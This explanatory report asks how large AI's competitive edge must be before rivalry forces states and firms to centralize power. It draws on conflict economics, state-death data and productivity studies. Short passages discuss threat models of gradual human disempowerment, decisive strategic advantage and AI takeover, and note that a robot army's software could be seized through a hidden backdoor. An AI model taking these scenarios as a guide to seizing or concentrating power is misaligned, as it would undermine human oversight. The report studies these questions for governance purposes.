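# How large AI's competitive advantage must be to make centralizing adoption compulsory

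## What it means for competition to make centralized AI compulsory

Governments and companies adopt artificial intelligence (AI) partly because their rivals do. Some writers argue that military and economic rivalry will push states into using AI in ways that concentrate power, whatever their leaders or citizens would prefer. On this view, a state that kept a human officer in every decision to fire a weapon, broke up its largest technology companies, or refused to let machines watch its streets would lose ground to states that did not, and would eventually copy them or give way to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, predicts this sort of pressure on both firms and governments. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would become uncompetitive, and countries that rely on people for defense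 or economic planning would fall behind countries that give more power to machines.

Centralizing adoption means using AI in a form that moves decisions, resources or coercive power to fewer people. A holdout is a state or firm that declines that form, though it may use a great deal of AI in other ways. The edge is the factor by which an adopter becomes stronger or more productive relative to a rival that does not adopt, so an edge of 1.2 means 20% stronger or more productive. Centralizing becomes compulsory, in the sense used here, once a holdout can expect to lose more by holding out than by centralizing, even though it can still refuse. That point is the threshold for compulsion, and it depends on the edge, the holdout's exposure and what is at stake.

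Automation and centralization are different, though writers often conflate them. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about power passing from people to AI systems, which could happen even if thousands of firms each automated independently. Centralization concerns which people keep control and how many.

### Permission and pressure

A technology permits a political change when it makes the change possible or easy. Facial recognition cameras permit a city to log everyone who crosses a square, but the city can decline to. Rivals force a change on each other when those that decline it lose territory, markets or independence.

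Scholars of technology argued for decades over how much of history fits each description. From the 1960s to the 1980s, some of them, such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul, wrote of technology almost as a force with its own direction. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied how people had designed bicycles or aircraft and found rival visions, dead ends and ordinary human choices. One well-known reply to the determinists was that technology merely opens a door. The political scientist Allan Dafoe accepted that image in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

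Dafoe developed this account in 2015 and called it military-economic adaptationism. A person or a small community can build nearly anything it likes, for reasons of taste or belief. To spread, a way of living needs resources, so it must compete economically with others. Societies also face military competition, which is rare in any given year but which few have escaped over several centuries. People may therefore shape technology freely in the short run and at small scale, while competition narrows what survives at large scale. Constructivists and determinists can both be right because they study different scales.

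Two of Dafoe's cases show this mechanism. Britain first generated electricity in small local plants, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought better suited to the country's idea of democracy. When war made the extra cost of this arrangement unbearable, Britain moved toward a national grid. Here competition favored the centralized form itself. In Japan, by Dafoe's account, the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. That choice held for roughly 200 years. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what the cannon could do, and promised to return with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set about learning Western industry as fast as it could.

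Japan's case is unusually clear, as Dafoe says, and it also shows how much freedom competition can leave a state, since Japan held out for two centuries. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom.

Competition can also put pressure on states without a war, because they try to foresee what would happen if they fell behind. Compulsion therefore depends partly on forecasts, which can be wrong. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative. Leaders who overestimate AI's competitive advantage might centralize out of fear when a holdout would have survived, in which case rivalry would have caused the change but not required it.

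*Technological Change and the International System*, which covers the past two hundred years, finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated among states, and links this to fear of attack or coercion. That supports the link from rivalry to adoption but leaves open whether the adopters had to centralize. Survivorship bias is also a risk, because studying only the winners can't show which of their shared traits helped them win. In *No True Scotland*, an essay on technological paths that societies did and did not take, criticalmaas gives cases that fit poorly with the idea that competition favors technologically advanced states: established Bronze Age states fell to the Sea Peoples, who lacked their technology, and complex supply chains left some states more exposed to ecological shocks. Dafoe also concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the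 modern era, though the claim that a country risks losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics.

### The argument in five steps

Applied to AI, the case for compulsion has five parts.

1. AI gives its adopters an edge. It makes an army stronger or an economy more productive than it would otherwise be, by an amount that matters.
2. The edge decides contests. A stronger side does not always win, and in some kinds of contest a 20% advantage barely moves the odds.
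3. Competitors that lag are punished. They lose territory, shrink, go bankrupt or have to copy the leader. If laggards merely grow a little more slowly, they can go on lagging for as long as they like.
4. The edge outlasts imitation and countermeasures. A holdout that can buy the capability a few years later, or blunt it with a cheap tactic, can afford to wait.
5. Only the centralizing form delivers the edge. If a state can get the same strength from AI while leaving power dispersed, then rivalry compels it to adopt AI and leaves the form to its own choice.

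The conclusion requires all five steps. If AI doubles an army's strength but the likely opponent would never attack, because of an ocean or a nuclear arsenal, the third step fails and there is no compulsion. If only the fifth step fails, the state adopts AI everywhere but still has no competitive reason to concentrate power. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance and treated the steps as independent would give the whole argument about a 33% chance. At 90% each, the figure is 59%. The steps are not independent, since a very large edge makes the second, third and fourth more likely. It raises the likelihood of the fifth much less, because we can infer little from the size of an advantage about how many people must control it.

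Imitation can also be how competition compels centralization. A holdout that can copy quickly loses little by waiting, but if it eventually has to copy the centralized form, it has only postponed the change. Japan, for example, waited and then modernized in a hurry. Competition fails outright to compel centralization only where the holdout can adopt the useful part without the rest, or can counter the advantage without copying anything.

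The fifth step is the political one, and Dafoe's account does not provide it. Competition favors whatever wins, which may be dispersed rather than centralized. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022) suggests that liberty may have grown after the industrial revolution because human labor complemented the new machinery, so national strength depended on educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could reverse this if it replaces labor and frees rulers from needing their citizens' support. This claim is conditional, and settling it requires evidence on whether AI favors centralization. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) had already examined the claim that technical systems can embody specific forms of power. Winner's best-known contrast, as Dafoe recounts it, is between nuclear power, which calls for central development and heavy security, and solar or wind power, which do not.

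Military history complicates both the first and fifth steps. According to a passage reproduced by the Dupuy Institute, which studies past combat, no new weapon except strategic nuclear weapons has changed the balance of power until an army built it into a new system of tactics. If that is right, the advantage comes from the weapon and the organization together, so an adopter may have to reorganize to get it. That wouldn't establish that the adopter must centralize, because several kinds of reorganization might work, and the passage doesn't imply that the more centralized kind works best.

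If a step in this argument fails, competition no longer makes centralizing compulsory, but other reasons to centralize remain. Kulveit and colleagues list "enhanced control" as an incentive separate from rivalry between states: AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not build their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction. A ruler may want that control even without a foreign rival, and may still cite foreign competition to justify it. Companies also have an interest in calling adoption necessary. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the AI giants profit from the race whichever side pulls ahead, and that democracies can push back with antitrust law, human-rights protections and public alternatives to corporate AI.

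### Three kinds of centralization

Power over an army, over an economy and over a society can each become more concentrated without the others following at once.

Military command becomes more centralized when fewer people are needed to carry out an order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a force of drones and robots designed to be totally loyal. Unlike human soldiers, these machines could not refuse to fire. The paper also notes that an enemy or insider who got into the controlling software, through a cyberattack or a hidden backdoor, could use the force as well as disable it. A more centralized military might therefore act faster but also be easier to lose all at once.

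Control of the economy can concentrate in a state or in a few firms. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared talking points for Congress in case anyone proposed breaking up the company. He planned to answer, in words Dafoe quotes, that a breakup would undermine a "key asset for America" and "strengthen Chinese companies." This is a short version of the argument from rivalry, and it skips the fifth step by assuming that the country needs the asset in one piece. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, treats concentrated control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology as a durable form of economic power, and holds that such power tends to entrench itself. The paper draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that a dominant firm can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to want it, so economic and political power reinforce each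 other.

Political power over society is a government's reach into the lives of people who might oppose it. AI can turn hours of video of a public square into a searchable record of who was there, when, and doing what. Dafoe expects such tools to give the state the advantage where citizens and authorities are in an uneasy standoff. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with good enough systems might predict unrest and stop it before it put any real pressure on the government.

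Rivalry affects these three unequally. Faster command helps directly against a foreign enemy, and Dafoe expects speed to matter so much in cyberwar that a human could not approve each action. Domestic surveillance helps a government against its own citizens and strengthens the country only indirectly, such as by catching spies or keeping factories running. Strong evidence that competition will automate armies would therefore be only weak evidence that it will produce police states.

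### Decisive strategic advantage and smaller edges

Discussions of AI and power often focus on the most extreme advantage an actor could have. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the period and the rivals. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from attack itself, now and later.

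Experts disagree about whether AI could give anyone such a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their opinions into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first builder of superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds in every domain, to gain one. In this view, AI would take over AI research, and the leader would keep pulling further ahead of its competitors. It would then use its systems to develop weapons and defenses that could easily neutralize opponents. The "extinction" camp largely agrees about the pace but doubts that anyone would stay in control. The "replacement" camp expects AI to do much of the work people now do, without giving any one actor the military means to defeat all the others.

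Competition can make centralizing compulsory whichever side of that dispute is right. Bostrom's term describes what a leader could do to the whole world, while a holdout has to consider what it would lose itself. In 1853 the United States was nowhere near dominating the world, but a few of its steamships were enough to end Japan's policy of isolation. In markets, an even smaller advantage can be enough. A firm that earns a 3% margin can fail when its rivals cut their costs by 5%, an advantage of about 1.05 times, and lower their prices to match. A state with an exposed border and a province it could not bear to lose might reasonably centralize for an advantage that an island state would ignore.

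The belief that a decisive advantage is coming can still make leaders willing to sacrifice more. Dafoe uses a standard model of a contest in which both sides give up what they bid but only one wins the prize. With two rational players, each gives up on average a third of what the prize is worth to it. If a leader thought the prize was as far above the status quo as the status quo is above nuclear war, the model implies that the leader would accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Compared with that risk, giving up the dispersal of power at home would seem a small sacrifice. Dafoe warns that real leaders could do worse than the model predicts, since they may be overconfident or care about winning for its own sake.

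An advantage that was already decisive would put very little pressure on rivals to centralize, because a follower that the leader can disarm at will gains nothing by centralizing late. The pressure is strongest earlier, while a rival still believes it can catch up, but even then the rival has other options. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that China, seeing the United States begin to pull clearly ahead, would use force to stop it while it still could.

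## How to state the threshold: advantage, exposure, stakes and cost

Centralizing has a cost, partly in money and disruption but mostly in the danger that whoever gains control at home will abuse it. Competition compels a holdout to pay that cost when

chance the edge is tested × added chance of losing × loss from defeat > cost of centralizing

This inequality is original to this report, though its parts are standard in the economics of conflict. Exposure is the chance that someone tests the edge during the years the leaders are planning for. The added chance of losing is the holdout's chance of losing if it stays as it is, minus its chance of losing if it matches its rival.

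The relevant edge is the strength of the centralizing form of AI adoption divided by the strength of the best other use of AI. The baseline should not be an army without AI, since few of those who refuse to centralize would also give up AI. If AI makes an army twice as strong under tight central control and 1.8 times as strong without that control, the edge is about 1.1.

### From an edge to the odds

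Economists turn strength into odds with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from what each brings to the fight. Gordon Tullock used the most common version in 1980 to study how people compete for government favors. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, economists have applied the same family of formulas to advertising, sport and war. Unlike Lanchester's laws, which describe how two forces wear each other down, it gives only the odds of the final result. If R is one side's strength divided by the other's, that side wins with probability

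R^m / (1 + R^m)

The exponent m, or decisiveness, sets how much relative strength affects the chance of winning. When m is 1, a side twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three. When m is 4, it wins sixteen times in seventeen. As m approaches zero, each side's chance of winning approaches one half, regardless of strength.

In a derivation by Jia that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the better performer wins. On this interpretation, a higher m means luck has less effect on the result.

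The odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' strengths, so 200 tanks against 100 give the same odds as 20 against 10. Another common formula uses the difference in strength, which would make the larger battle more lopsided. The ratio formula suits an advantage stated as a multiple. Economists usually keep m at or below 1. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) explain in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that this ensures the model has an equilibrium in which each side settles on one level of effort. Because that reason is mathematical, the convention isn't evidence that the outcomes of real wars depend that much on chance.

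The formula can also give one side better odds at equal strength. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use this to represent the defender's usual advantage, and Skaperdas and Vaidya use it to represent better military technology or favorable geography. If a defender would win 60% of the time at equal strength, an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength for an even chance when m is 1, but only about 1.1 times when m is 4. Another variant allows for draws, which matters because a stalemate may be as good as a victory for a holdout that only wants to survive.

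### What an edge is worth

Suppose a holdout and its rival start out equal, the rival centralizes, and the risk of war between them is 2% a year. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%.

If the rival's edge is 1.2 and m is 1, the holdout's chance of losing a war rises from 50% to about 54.5%. Multiplying the extra 4.5 percentage points by 40% gives 1.8%, so the holdout should centralize only if it would give up less than 1.8% of what it would lose in defeat. If the edge is 2 and m is 4, the chance of losing rises to 94% and the threshold to about 18%.

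If a country fears dictatorship at home exactly as much as defeat abroad, the smaller edge justifies centralizing only if centralizing raises the chance of dictatorship by less than 1.8 percentage points. With the larger edge, the limit is 18 points.

With the same 40% chance of war, these are the highest prices worth paying, as a share of the cost of defeat:

| Edge | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
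| 1.05 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 1.2 | 1.8% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 18.5% | 19.9% |

No figure in this table could exceed 20%, however large the edge, because a side that starts with even odds has only 50 percentage points to lose, and the 40% chance of war reduces those to 20. Beyond a certain point, then, the size of AI's edge matters less than the chance of war. If the risk of war were 0.5% a year, the 25-year chance would be about 12%, and every figure would fall by roughly 70%.

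The pressure also falls mostly on close rivals. With m at 4, an opponent's edge of 1.2 raises a holdout's chance of losing by 17.5 points if the two started level, but by only 1.3 points, from 1.2% to 2.5%, if the holdout started three times as strong.

The assumption most likely to mislead is that the risk of war stays the same. Suppose that the rival's edge of 1.2, with m at 1, also makes it bolder, so that the chance of war over 25 years rises from 40% to 60%. The holdout's overall chance of defeat then rises from 20% to about 33%. The holdout could justify giving up nearly 13% of what it would lose in defeat, seven times the earlier figure, and almost all of the increase comes from the higher chance of war.

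A rival can also use an edge without fighting. The economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote in *The Dark Side of the Force* that what a nation can win through diplomacy depends largely on what would happen if war came. Under one rule that Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyze, the two sides divide whatever they dispute in proportion to their chances of winning. With an edge of 1.2 and m at 1, the holdout would lose 4.5% of the value of each dispute. If each dispute were worth a twentieth of what the holdout would lose in a defeat, eight of them would do as much harm as the risk of war in the example.

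The inequality applies to a state that has not centralized when its rival already has. If both centralize, the odds return to even and each has taken on the drawbacks of centralizing without gaining any security. Competition can therefore compel two states to centralize even though both would prefer that neither did, so an agreement not to centralize could be valuable if they could enforce it.

### When the weaker side fights harder

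A poorer state can match a richer one in strength, because states choose how much to arm. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, sets out Hirshleifer's basic model, in which two sides divide their resources between guns and butter and then split all the butter according to their guns. When m is 1, both sides buy the same amount of guns as long as the richer has less than three times the resources of the poorer. If one has 200 units of resources and the other 100, each spends 75 on guns. The poorer side spends three quarters of its resources this way, but it gets even odds and half the butter.

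Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Examples include the Vietnam War and the poor nomads who preyed on rich cities and empires. Once the richer side has more than three times the resources, the poorer side puts everything into guns and still falls behind, though by less than the difference in resources would suggest.

Better weapons lose some of their value in the same way. If two sides in this model have equal resources but one has weapons twice as good, the side with worse weapons puts about 59% of its resources into arms and the other side about 41%. The odds then favor the better-armed side by 1.4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. A holdout could therefore offset part of an AI edge by spending more on arms, but that spending is a cost of holding out and belongs on the left of the inequality. The model probably exaggerates this response because it assumes the two sides compete for everything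 they produce, while most states expect to keep most of what they produce.

### When independent rivals cannot last

The worked example treats war as a single event. If the winner takes resources that help it win again, a small lead may grow until one side dominates. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when rivals with no authority above them can coexist. Hirshleifer used "anarchy" to mean a kind of order in which each party works its own resources and fights to keep or extend them. Examples in the book version (Hirshleifer, 2009) include international struggles for resources and gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago.

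Anarchy lasts in this model only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. If either condition fails, the system can collapse into a hierarchy, or into what Hirshleifer called amorphy, where nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, like fish in the open sea. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, says that the collapse in Hirshleifer's model comes abruptly, when decisiveness exceeds 1.

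An m of 1 is a natural dividing line because, over repeated fights, a lead shrinks when m is below 1 and grows when m is above it. Suppose two sides spend the same share of their resources on fighting each round, then divide everything in proportion to their odds. A resource ratio of R in one round becomes R^m in the next. With m at 0.5, a lead of 1.2 shrinks to 1.10 and then to 1.05. With m at 1.5, it grows to 1.3, then 1.5, and reaches about 4 after five rounds.

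A side's income can fall below what it needs to survive even when the two sides stay equal. In the guns-and-butter model, equal rivals each put a share m/(1 + m) of their resources into arms, where m measures how decisive fighting is. That share is a third when m is 0.5 and half when m is 1. As m rises, both sides become poorer, and one already near the minimum may not survive.

For a state considering AI, greater decisiveness therefore makes a rival's edge more damaging to the state's odds in a single contest. It also increases the loss from defeat, since a state that loses now will be weaker in the next contest. But the hierarchy in Hirshleifer's model is between rivals. The model treats each side as a single actor with no internal politics, so it doesn't describe how a few people could come to dominate a state.

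The result also depends on that simplification. Hausken instead divided each side into individuals who would each prefer to let others do the fighting, and found that fighting and production can coexist even at a decisiveness well above 1, although the balance becomes easier to upset. Real armies and countries also have shirkers, so high decisiveness alone would not prove that a system of independent states was about to collapse.

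### When the threat of war centralizes states

Hirshleifer's model leaves out how a ruler gains control of a country's resources. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, make this central to their account of Europe after 1500. They point out that rulers in medieval Europe, precolonial Bali and early China fought constantly for centuries without building bureaucracies to collect money for their armies. This challenges the usual view, which they associate with the sociologist Charles Tilly, that war made states because rulers needed such bureaucracies to fund their armies. China is a doubtful example, since the Warring States period ended with the centralized Qin empire.

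In their model, two rulers each decide how many districts to bring under central taxation. Local nobles lose income when this happens, so the ruler has to buy them off or crush them, and each further district is harder than the last. War may then break out. Both rulers spend their revenue on fighting, and the winner takes the later revenue of both countries. The odds follow a contest success function in which λ, the sensitivity of military strength to money, plays the part of m. If the two countries are alike, each ruler ends up raising revenue of

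(1/c) × [1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)]

where θ is the chance of war and c measures how strongly the nobles resist. In peace, θ is zero and the ruler raises 1/c.

The threat of war increases centralization only if λ is greater than 3. Revenue improves a ruler's chance of taking the other ruler's revenue, which is a reason to centralize. But a ruler with more revenue also has more to lose, and war uses up revenue. With a 40% chance of war, rulers centralize 20% less than they would in peace if λ is 1, and 10% more if λ is 4.

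The figure of 3 holds only if the model has a symmetric equilibrium. Gennaioli and Voth prove that there is a single equilibrium when λ is at most 1, where war always reduces centralization, but at higher values there may be none or several. They therefore also use a linear contest function. In that version, the threat of war increases centralization if λ is greater than three quarters of c, but λ is on a different scale, so the two cutoffs aren't directly comparable.

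In the straight-line version, if one country is more divided than the other, the threat of war over a middle range of λ leads the cohesive country to centralize more and the divided country to centralize less. The divided country's ruler expects to lose anyway, and so has less reason to build a state that someone else may capture. A contest can therefore be very dangerous for a state without making centralization worthwhile. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only 5% of it by 1780, and Poland's neighbors later divided the whole country among themselves.

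The model also predicts who attacks when rulers can choose whether to fight. The richer ruler attacks if money strongly affects the result, but the poorer one attacks if money hardly matters, because the odds are then close to even and the prize is large. So a holdout with a small disadvantage may be a less tempting target than its rival when the outcome of war depends largely on chance.

Gennaioli and Voth tested whether money came to matter more in war, using 374 European battles from 1500 to 1800. Before 1650, the richer power won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650, richer powers won more often and were up to three times as likely to win as their opponents. They attribute this change to the "Military Revolution," the costly shift to cannon-proof fortresses, standing armies and professional navies.

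The regressions give only weak evidence that revenue mattered more after 1650. They use at most 257 of the battles, only 38 of them from before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 after, and the difference is only about a third of its standard error. By a rough conversion, the later estimate implies an exponent λ of about 1 in the contest function, far below 3. But a side with slightly better odds in each battle can have much better odds of winning a war made up of many battles, so λ may have been higher for wars than for battles.

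Evidence on taxes fits the model better. In England, tax revenue per person rose from 1.5 days' wages in 1500 to 15.5 by the 1780s, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell slightly. Across 53 observations of countries in different periods, revenue was higher when money was more useful in battle, and the link was about two and a half times as strong in cohesive countries as in divided ones. After 1650, tax pressure had a 33% chance of falling in a given half-century in divided states, compared with 12.5% in cohesive ones. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not measuring cause and effect. Trade and other technology also changed during these centuries.

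*Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* cites other scholars' accounts, in which rivalry builds states only where the state is already fairly capable, or where dense population makes losing territory worse than fighting for it. These accounts draw partly on Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where the European pattern did not recur.

If AI works like early modern money, rivalry alone will not centralize states. Centralized adoption would have to matter a great deal to victory, and even then the leaders of a divided country might decide that the domestic fight was not worth having.

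### Whose cost counts

The inequality so far represents a state as a single actor with one set of losses. But the people who decide to centralize are often the ones who will hold the power afterward, so part of the cost on the right-hand side is a gain for them. A ruler whose private gain exceeds the private cost will centralize even at an edge of 1, where there is no competitive advantage, and in that case competition is at most a pretext.

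The rulers in Gennaioli and Voth's model are like this. They centralize in peacetime because it brings them revenue, while the nobles bear the loss. With a 40% chance of war and λ at 4, the threat of war makes them centralize further, but ten elevenths of the centralization would have happened without it. Someone who saw such a ruler building a tax bureaucracy during an arms race could easily conclude that the rival had caused all of it.

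Defeat also harms some people more than others. A defeated king might lose the throne, while many subjects would mainly pay their taxes to a new king. Gennaioli and Voth describe the wars of this period as often a private good for princes seeking glory. But subjects could still suffer badly from losing. Frederick the Great paid for between a third and a half of Prussia's costs in the Seven Years' War with money taken from occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania.

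The foreign threat and AI's competitive advantage may both be real even if a leader gains from centralizing power, and citizens with accurate information might accept centralization themselves. One test of the leader's motive is whether the leader would still centralize if the rival disappeared. Another is to offer a form of AI that gives the same strength but leaves power dispersed, which a leader who only wants security would have no reason to refuse.

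Competition can also favor rulers without making anyone more secure. Skaperdas (2011) argues that self-governing communities have trouble surviving because they struggle to provide security, both at home and against outsiders. Rulers who treat the state as their property are more stable competitors, but their fights with each other for power use up all the savings from organizing security publicly. On this account, a self-governing community faces real pressure to give in, even though its members may end up no better off if it does.

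However, rulers who centralized power sometimes accepted limits on it. Gennaioli and Voth extend their model to allow such limits, for example an assembly that keeps part of the revenue. Local nobles who share the revenue resist less, so a ruler under military pressure can gain by giving up some control to collect more. They cite Mark Dincecco's finding that between 1650 and 1913, European governments with constraints on the ruler raised more in taxes than absolutist or fragmented ones.

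## What happens to states and firms that do not keep up

A rival's advantage forces a holdout to adopt AI only if falling behind would harm the holdout more than it can accept. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument that falling behind is this harmful in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where he compared states to firms in a market. A state that neglects its security risks decline or destruction, much as an unprofitable firm risks bankruptcy. Successful practices spread because competition removes some of the states and firms that lack them, and because others copy the leaders in time to survive, which Waltz called socialization. Selection pressure is the combined strength of these effects, or the extent to which laggards disappear, shrink or have to copy.

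Centralized AI could spread simply because states and firms without it fail, even if no leader correctly judged that it was worthwhile. As Mearsheimer (2009) explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz disliked the word "rationality" and assumed that states often act foolishly and suffer for it. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this reasoning to economists who wrote around 1950, when evidence was growing that managers did not calculate profits as theory assumed. One of them, Stephen Enke, compared surviving businesses to the houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night, which are no cleverer than the flies dying outside.

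Critics replied that competition is rarely so harsh. The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that nothing makes new firms appear faster than a market can support them, so mediocre firms may survive alongside the best. The objection applies even more to states. Rendall names Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands, all of which dropped out of great-power competition and outlived stronger states. Luck and geography also matter a great deal. Germany overran Belgium and Norway in the Second World War but not Switzerland or Sweden, and cleverer foreign policy is unlikely to explain the difference.

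Waltz answered that although few states die, their fortunes still rise and fall, and the fittest more often reach the top and stay there. Rendall thinks this is a good reply but points out that competition then selects for keeping a high rank rather than for surviving. Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive, but remaining a great power is hard, and the states that do it tend to act as if they wanted influence more than safety. On this account, a great power that declined to centralize AI might lose its rank, while a state with no such rank would risk much less. Rendall also argues that voters in democracies mostly want security, and that elections favor politicians who share that preference. Some democracies might therefore accept a lower rank to keep power dispersed at home.

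A practice can also spread without giving the state that started it a lasting advantage. Nationalism let Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe, but Germany copied it, united, and then overtook France. The first state to centralize its AI could likewise gain nothing lasting if others copy it.

### How often states have died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of why states die. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, as after annexation or a military occupation. According to a Hebrew essay by Linda Kinstler (2026), Fazal's *State Death* (2007) finds that 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died. About 50 states, nearly a quarter of the total, died violently. *State Death* also reports that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

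Most state deaths happened before 1945. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, puts the average from 1816 to 1945 at one every three years, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. That is a risk of roughly 0.5% a year for each state, or 12% over 25 years. At the same rate, today's world would lose about one state a year. Instead, violent state death has virtually ceased since 1945, according to Fazal (2004) in *State Death in the International System*. North Vietnam's absorption of South Vietnam in 1975 is one of the few exceptions.

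Fazal attributes the decline mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and had an interest in enforcing. Trade also gave countries access to each other's resources without war, and nuclear weapons made great powers more cautious. Selection pressure on states therefore depends partly on what other states will tolerate, and could return. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), Fazal warned that the norm was crumbling after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

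Secure borders have let some very weak states last. Fazal cites research by Boaz Atzili on Zaire, whose dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because the country did not need a strong army to keep its territory. Even among states eliminated by force after 1816, about half later came back, and nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor of their return.

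Which states died matters most for the argument about AI. Fazal's 2004 study followed states over time and found only a tenuous link between power and survival. Controlling for power and alliances, it found that states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die than others, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. Korea, which Japan annexed after wars with China and Russia, was one of these states. A better army might have helped Korea, but no technology could have changed its location.

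One serious objection is that the usual lists of states leave out many that lost. Griffiths (2025) says that most statistical studies reaching back to the nineteenth century cover only about a tenth of the states that existed then. Hundreds of others, mostly in Africa and Asia, had largely disappeared by the early twentieth century as European colonialism spread. Fazal similarly says that the dataset would have shown far more state deaths in North America and Australia if it had included Indigenous nations.

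These missing states often faced opponents with much better weapons and far more money, so leaving them out could hide the effect of a very large edge. But diplomatic standing also affected whom the colonial powers attacked. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Sindh but never opened diplomatic missions there, and Fazal says this was often a prelude to invasion. The colonial record is good evidence that many weaker states can vanish within a century, but weaker evidence that catching up in technology would have saved them. It also provides little evidence about the effect of an edge of 1.2 between states of similar size.

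### How far behind a firm can fall

Firms also survive with large disadvantages, even though markets are where Waltz's comparison is most likely to hold, because failure is common there. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes, on average, about 1.9 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. For China and India, Syverson cites Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow's finding of average ratios above five to one.

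An edge of 1.2 looks ordinary by this standard. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the plants in a typical US industry are already at least 1.2 times as productive as the median plant, yet the median plant stays in business. In the earlier example, a firm with a 3% margin failed when its rivals cut costs by 5%. That would happen only if the firm sold much the same product as its rivals, to customers who could easily switch.

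Many firms are less exposed because they have loyal customers, pay lower wages or work in buildings they paid for long ago. Others are protected by distance, much as Japan was by the sea. Ready-mixed concrete hardens too quickly to travel far, so its makers compete only with plants nearby. Syverson found in a 2004 study that fewer inefficient producers survived where construction was dense and buyers had many plants to choose from. AI may remove some of this protection, since distance does not shield a firm that sells software or advice online.

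Policy can shelter firms too. Hsieh and Klenow's *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009) estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30% to 50% in China and 40% to 60% in India if capital and labor were distributed among plants as efficiently as in the United States. Inefficient plants in both countries kept workers and capital that other plants could have used better, which is possible only where competition is weak or the state protects the inefficient plants.

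Falling behind is still risky for a firm, because less productive plants are more likely to close. Part of the measured gap also reflects higher prices rather than greater efficiency, since economists usually measure output by its sales value. The ratios also compare plants at a single moment, and a plant's position changes over time. Syverson reports that typically 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or lag carries over to the next year. At that rate, a plant 30% below average this year would be about 18% to 24% below it next year, so many of the plants at the bottom will either recover or close. Firms can survive for a while against rivals nearly twice as productive, but it is less clear how many could survive if that gap lasted for decades.

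Because the survivors differ so much, it is also hard to tell from history which traits helped them survive. Bagg, in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, notes that biologists don't assume a trait is useful because it has lasted, since it may have spread by chance. Social practices are even harder to explain by their usefulness, because they face many more kinds of pressure and researchers can seldom run experiments on them. If most states eventually centralized their AI, that alone wouldn't show that competition had required it.

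### Pressure without elimination

Since 1945, powerful states have more often replaced other states' governments than annexed their land. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier regime in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978. Both countries survived, but their leaders lost power. Because leaders decide whether to adopt a technology, the low rate of state death may greatly understate the risk to them.

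*Technological Change and the International System*, by Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad, models how the fear of losing disputes with other countries can push a government to adopt new technology. In the model, established firms lobby against the technology, consumers want it, and the government weighs both against the chance of a dispute with another country. A much weaker country backs down and loses what was at stake without a fight. If the two countries are close in strength, both stand firm and either may win. When countries are more equal in power, a government has more potential opponents against whom a little extra strength would change the result, so it has more reason to overrule the firms that object.

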